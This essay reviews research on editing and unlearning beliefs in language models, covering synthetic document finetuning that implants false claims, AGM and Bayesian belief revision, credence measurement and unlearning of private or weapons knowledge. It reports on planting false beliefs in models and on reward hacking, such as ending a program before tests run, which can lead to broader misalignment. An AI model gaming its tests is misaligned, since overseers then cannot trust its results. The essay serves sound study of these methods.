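Newer work tries to change a belief with thousands of documents instead of one sentence. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), another language model writes news articles, textbook passages and papers that take a claim for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages per claim.

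One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use it when writing code for a smart oven, and even when estimating a bakery's equipment budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. SDF models generally used their false beliefs in such tasks, while AlphaEdit models generally did not. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because it works on single-sentence facts and had to be given a whole story clause by clause, but a real correction would need to include the whole story.

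SDF beliefs also mostly survived pressure, except the most absurd ones. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states could still tell most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though they missed the most plausible ones.

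This considerably changes Hase's account, because the failure to spread seems specific to narrow edits. Training that changes the weights more broadly can also change answers to distantly related questions. Part of the improvement probably comes from the documents themselves, which state many of the consequences that a single-sentence edit leaves the model to infer. The result also suggests that true corrections might take hold more easily than falsehoods, because they fit with the rest of what the model has learned, although these experiments planted falsehoods and didn't test that. The broader training loses the precision that made editing attractive, and it uses forty thousand documents per fact, compared with the 20 to 40 training steps of an ordinary edit.

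Later studies have found limits that the early tests missed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the checks run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways. Telling the model in a training prompt that the hacking is acceptable prevents this, so the researchers tried to implant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents. The model seemed to accept the idea and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment measure, depending on the run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents.

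In a control experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did shape what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one. This is a problem for correcting beliefs, which always requires overriding an old one. The cake experiment shows that plain facts can be easier to override, but Hase ultimately wants to control what models believe about values and goals, and reward hacking is much closer to those than facts about baking are.

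Models may not learn from the documents as a rational reader would, either. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that training on documents that flag a claim as false makes models believe the claim, whereas a Bayesian agent would treat the denial as evidence against it. The same happened with claims labelled as fiction, and the effect appeared in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. To fix an error, it may therefore be better to write documents that state the truth without mentioning the error, because an article debunking it could reinforce it.

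SDF also has side effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report that models given SDF for a single fact got worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. They tried training one model on documents about ten thousand claims, each with its claim stated in the prompt, so that the model would believe any claim placed there. This largely preserved the model's sense of what is real and avoids a new training run for each fact, but the beliefs gave way more easily when a user pushed back. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal and conservative conversations also shifted their political views less on questions further from the training topics.

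The 2024 test is still the stricter one about how confident the edited model should be. Slocum and colleagues scored whether a reply fitted the implanted claim or the true one, so a model that became certain Ada was a musician would score as well as one that put the chance at 76.5%.

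## What should a model believe after an edit or an unlearning request?

For most real edits, nobody can say exactly what the model should believe afterwards. The Bayesian test avoided this problem by using an invented world, but Hase and colleagues argue in the same 2024 paper that edits to real facts have no comparable standard of correctness. They see editing as a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs given new information, which philosophers have not solved.

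The dominant theory dates from 1985 and takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, together with everything that follows logically from them. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds p and removes whatever contradicts it, and one can build it from the other two operations:

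K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

In words, the agent first gives up the belief that p is false, then adds p.

It is hard to choose which beliefs to give up. Someone who believes that every swan in the park is white, and that a certain bird there is a swan, may discover that the bird is black. One of the old beliefs must then go, but logic doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, but no single theory is generally accepted. AGM also treats belief as all or nothing. Hase and colleagues therefore use Bayesian theory, which allows degrees of belief, as their gold standard, though it also leaves many questions open.

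### The twelve problems

Five of the problems they list concern what an edited model should do:

1. Background beliefs: what a new fact implies depends on what the model already believed.
2. Many possible worlds: a new fact may be true in several different ways.
3. Complete corrigibility: developers want a model to accept any edit, even one with consequences that nobody can work out, such as that the moon is made of cheese.
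4. Missing context: an edit comes with no source, evidence or conversation.
5. Coherence at all cost: working out every consequence uses computing power that the model could spend on its task.

Three concern the tests:

6. Entailment: if a new species turns out to be a vertebrate, experts may disagree about how likely it is to be venomous.
7. Vague claims: one dataset used in editing research marks "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true.
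8. Error correction: a useful test needs questions that the model gets wrong, and as models improve, these become the hardest questions to write answers for.

The last four concern whether models have beliefs that anyone can edit:

9. A model may be a simulator of many agents instead of an agent itself.
10. It may be more like a database.
11. It may never have learned how to update its beliefs.
12. It has more than one way of expressing confidence, and an edit may change the wrong one.

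Some of these problems are deeper than others. More careful datasets could remove the vague claims, for instance, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking research has similar data problems. But better data would not solve the problem of many possible worlds.

### A fact that could be true in several ways

Suppose a reliable source reveals that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but it is unclear which world that is here. So nobody can specify the right answer to a test question about Obama's nationality for a model edited to believe that the two are compatriots.

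A Bayesian calculation gives an answer, but it can depend on tiny differences in background beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 99.8% probability to Obama being American and 0.1% to his being Canadian, and the reverse for Trudeau. If the men's nationalities are independent, "both American" and "both Canadian" are equally likely, at 0.998 × 0.001. Given that the men have the same nationality, the model should then assign each possibility a probability of about 50%.

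Suppose a second model gives Trudeau a 0.2% chance of being American and a 99.7% chance of being Canadian. The comparison becomes 0.998 × 0.002 against 0.001 × 0.997, so "both American" is now twice as likely as "both Canadian". The two models would have seemed identical before the edit, but they should give different answers after it. A fair test would have to measure such background beliefs first, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had done so.

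The same gap appears whenever an edit only denies something. If a model is edited to believe that the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't specify where the model should believe the prime minister lives instead. Unlearning often creates this gap because it removes an answer without supplying another.

### A fact with no source

Training a model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" gives it no other context. A person told the same thing would want to know who said so and whether it was a joke. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but resist false claims from users and further training by someone trying to remove its safeguards. Editing tests do not distinguish these cases, so it is unclear whether accepting a false statement should count as success or failure.

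Training on synthetic documents supplies some of the missing context, since a news article can include sources and reasons. But models do not reliably use such context, as Mayne and colleagues found with documents in which the claims were marked as false.

Hase and colleagues suspect that models have never learned to revise their beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and RLHF uses a fixed set of human ratings, so neither gives a model practice at adjusting its other beliefs to fit new information. An ordinary edit is a little more training of the same kind. Some setting of the weights should produce a model that believes the new fact and everything that follows from it, but there is no obvious reason why a few steps of training on one sentence should lead to that setting.

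They also cite evidence against this view. In 2024, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models sometimes learn more during finetuning from data that helps them predict later data than from noisy data, so in effect they learn which sources to trust. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, go further and argue that suitably trained models can hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally. They trained their models on carefully designed synthetic text, so their result suggests that language models lack this ability because of how they are usually trained, not because of an inherent limit.

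Larger models also seem to revise better when the evidence is in the prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayesian updating. *AGM-Bench* (2026) used 2,400 artificial scenarios to test seven models against AGM's conditions for rational revision. The models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they also changed beliefs that the information had no bearing on. Over successive revisions, they held on to claims that had been retracted.

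These results concern information that a model reads and can reason about. An edit changes the weights without the model reading the new fact as new information, so a model that revises its beliefs well in conversation could still respond badly to an edit.

### Whether there is a belief to edit

Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree. On one view, a model simulates these authors by inferring what sort of person would have written the text so far and continuing as that person would. Any beliefs then belong to the simulated author, and an edit alone does not specify whose beliefs should change. Hase gave Filan the example of a model that answers one wording of a question as an educated liberal would and another as a conservative expert would. The answers conflict, but the model itself may not hold contradictory beliefs.

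On another view, a model is a database. A database has no aim of storing only true or consistent information, so any contradictions in it are the fault of the people who built it.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), which Hase co-wrote, gives a criterion for when a model has beliefs. A belief must carry information and also aim at truth, meaning that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. Imagining doesn't aim at truth in this way, so there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant.

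By this criterion, a model that has only learned to predict text generally has no beliefs. The function of its internal states is to predict text, and they can do that well even if they represent the world falsely. Finetuning that rewards truthfulness can give those states the additional function of representing the world accurately, which would make them beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text selected for its truth might do the same.

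Human raters, however, can only reward what they think is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how closely a belief must be connected to the truth. Their standard is also stricter than the thin notion of belief that Hase had borrowed from Dennett. Filan asked why somebody who only wants to predict a model should care whether its beliefs aim at truth. Hase replied that prediction is easier when beliefs track the truth and stay separate from desires. That is a good reason to want models with such beliefs, but it is not evidence that current models have them. Hase's research statement includes the open question of how models represent truthfulness, and he announced a paper, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, in a 2026 *(Old) News* entry.

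If a model aims at truth, it has a reason to be coherent. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in the claim's negation, which add up to more than 1. One can measure its inaccuracy by summing the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). This gives 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce shows that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whichever claims are true.

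Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a truth-aiming model ought to be coherent after an edit, even though the edit is imposed from outside rather than inferred by the model. They also hold that Bayesian updating does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for one. This is in tension with the editing paper, which the same four people wrote with Xiang Zhou and which uses a Bayesian agent as its gold standard. The two positions can be reconciled by treating the Bayesian agent as a description of what developers want from an edit. Coherence alone would be too weak a standard for this, since a model could be coherent whether it treated Obama and Trudeau as both American or both Canadian.

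### Two ways of being 95% sure

Suppose an editor wants a model to be 95% confident that *Cowboy Carter* is Beyoncé's latest album. The model could express this by answering "Yes" with a probability of 95%, or by answering "Yes, I am 95% sure of it" every time. Editing the probability may not change the wording, so the model might still state its old level of confidence. Training it to state 95% every time pushes the probability of "Yes" to 100%, so anyone who looks only at that probability will think the model is certain.

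Hofweber and colleagues define credence by probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compute

credence(p) = A / (A + D),

where A is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and D is the total for replies that dissent. Evasive replies drop out. If a model assents with probability 0.57, dissents with 0.03 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95.

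They exclude remarks such as "I am quite sure" from the calculation, because these ought to match the credence and so cannot help to define it. By this definition, a model that always answers "Yes, I am 95% sure" has a credence of 1 and misreports it. That seems harsh, since many people would consider the answer well expressed. In the editing paper, Hase and colleagues decline to choose between uncertainty expressed in words and the model's probabilities, because RLHF may teach models to express uncertainty in words and can make the probabilities less reliable.

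The definition also assumes that the model answers honestly. Hofweber and colleagues call what it measures "revealed belief" and say the definition will not work for models that have developed the ability to lie. This is a serious limit for Hase's aim of controlling what models believe, since developers would especially want to check a deceptive model's beliefs.

### Unlearning as letting go

Hase applied the argument to unlearning on 18 July 2025, in a workshop talk at ICML, a large machine-learning conference held in Vancouver that year. In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase treats unlearning as the part of belief revision in which an agent gives up an old belief. This is called contraction in AGM, which assumes a perfect logician, whereas Hase has in mind an agent with limited reasoning.

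His example is a request to forget who was prime minister of the UK in 2020. The answer is Boris Johnson, who held office from July 2019 to September 2022. AGM's Success condition requires that the deleted belief no longer follow from the remaining beliefs. Removing one sentence does not satisfy this condition, because the dates of Johnson's term still imply the answer.

Hase then asks how the model should answer two related questions. The first is how many men have been prime minister. If the model forgets only that Johnson was prime minister in 2020, the number should stay the same, because he was also in office in 2019. If it forgets that he was ever prime minister, it should still know that somebody was, and become less sure of the number. The second is who was deputy prime minister in 2020. Nobody formally had that title, but Dominic Raab stood in for Johnson when he was in hospital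 that April. A model that remembers this can work out who the prime minister was, so it may have to forget this too.

Forget and retain sets don't cover questions whose answers should change, because every answer must either disappear or stay the same. Hase wants researchers also to test for desirable ripple effects, meaning changes that should follow in other answers. He says some editing papers do this, but he knows of no unlearning papers that do. He also calls ripple effects "highly subjective", which will make the tests hard to write.

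The invented example of Ada from the Bayesian test shows what a desirable ripple effect could be. Before any edit, she had a 58% chance of being an architect and a 24% chance of being a musician. If somebody deletes all eight sentences about her schooling, each school goes back to 50%, and

p(architect) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40,
p(musician) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The model's best guess about her job should change from architect to musician, even though nobody asked the model to forget it. If the retain set included her old job, this correct change would count as damage.

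Deleting the sentences and recalculating amounts to retraining without the data, which *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Ziyu Liu, 2024) also treats as the standard for unlearning. Ordinary Bayesian updating could not have produced the result, because it describes only how to gain evidence. In *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, Titelbaum (2007) had to extend the standard framework to handle forgetting. Hase's gold standard for editing therefore needs more work before it can be used for unlearning.

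AGM does not transfer neatly either. Its most disputed condition is Recovery,

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p,

which means that an agent who gives up p and later accepts it again regains everything lost along with it. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that she had a child, the reader should not go back to believing in both the son and the daughter. For a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, Recovery would be a disaster, because relearning one piece would bring back the rest.

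### When the aim is to keep something secret

Hase considers the objection to his account that unlearning may really be about preventing data leakage, resisting adversarial prompts or filtering content. He responds by quoting an early unlearning paper that describes its aim as forgetting "specific knowledge", and an editing paper on ripple effects. The quotations show that researchers describe their work in terms of knowledge and belief, but they don't show that belief revision is the right standard for every use of unlearning.

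The organisers of CleverHans Lab's *Beyond Algorithms*, a July 2026 workshop in Toronto, note that people now use unlearning to reduce bias, protect copyright and correct harmful behaviour, as well as to protect privacy. Hase's account fits best when the model believes something false. For example, *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs’ Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) uses unlearning to suppress false beliefs that lead a model to wrong answers.

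Removing a private phone number is different, because the model's belief about the number is true. Nothing is wrong with that belief by the criterion of Hofweber and colleagues, and losing it makes the model less accurate. The owner's request is a good reason to remove the number, but it isn't evidence that the number is wrong.

Hase describes the goal of unlearning as lowering confidence to "a state of appropriate uncertainty". This works well enough for a phone number, since a rational agent without the number would have almost no idea what it was. It is harder to apply to the fact that Johnson was prime minister in 2020. A model that has forgotten this but remembers that he was in office in 2019 and 2021 should be nearly certain that he was also in office in 2020. The appropriate uncertainty is then very low, so the model should still give the answer it was asked to forget.

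Weapons knowledge is the worst case for unlearning. The more rational a model is, the better it can rebuild a deleted step from the ordinary chemistry it keeps. Making the model genuinely uncertain may not help either. If it gives five possible methods a 20% chance each, an attacker who can try all five will find the right one, just as in the deletion tests that allowed several guesses. Much of the danger also comes from practical skill, such as working out why a procedure failed, and no single claim captures that skill.

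For weapons, then, the test should be how much an attacker can accomplish with the model's help, not whether the model has "appropriate uncertainty". Hase's interest in ripple effects is still useful here, because the connections between facts would show a developer which remaining knowledge could help someone recover the deleted material. He ends the talk by suggesting that unlearning "could be a uniquely effective tool" and supports this with a quotation about removing "certain undesirable capabilities", but his account of rational belief gives developers little guidance on when they have removed a capability.
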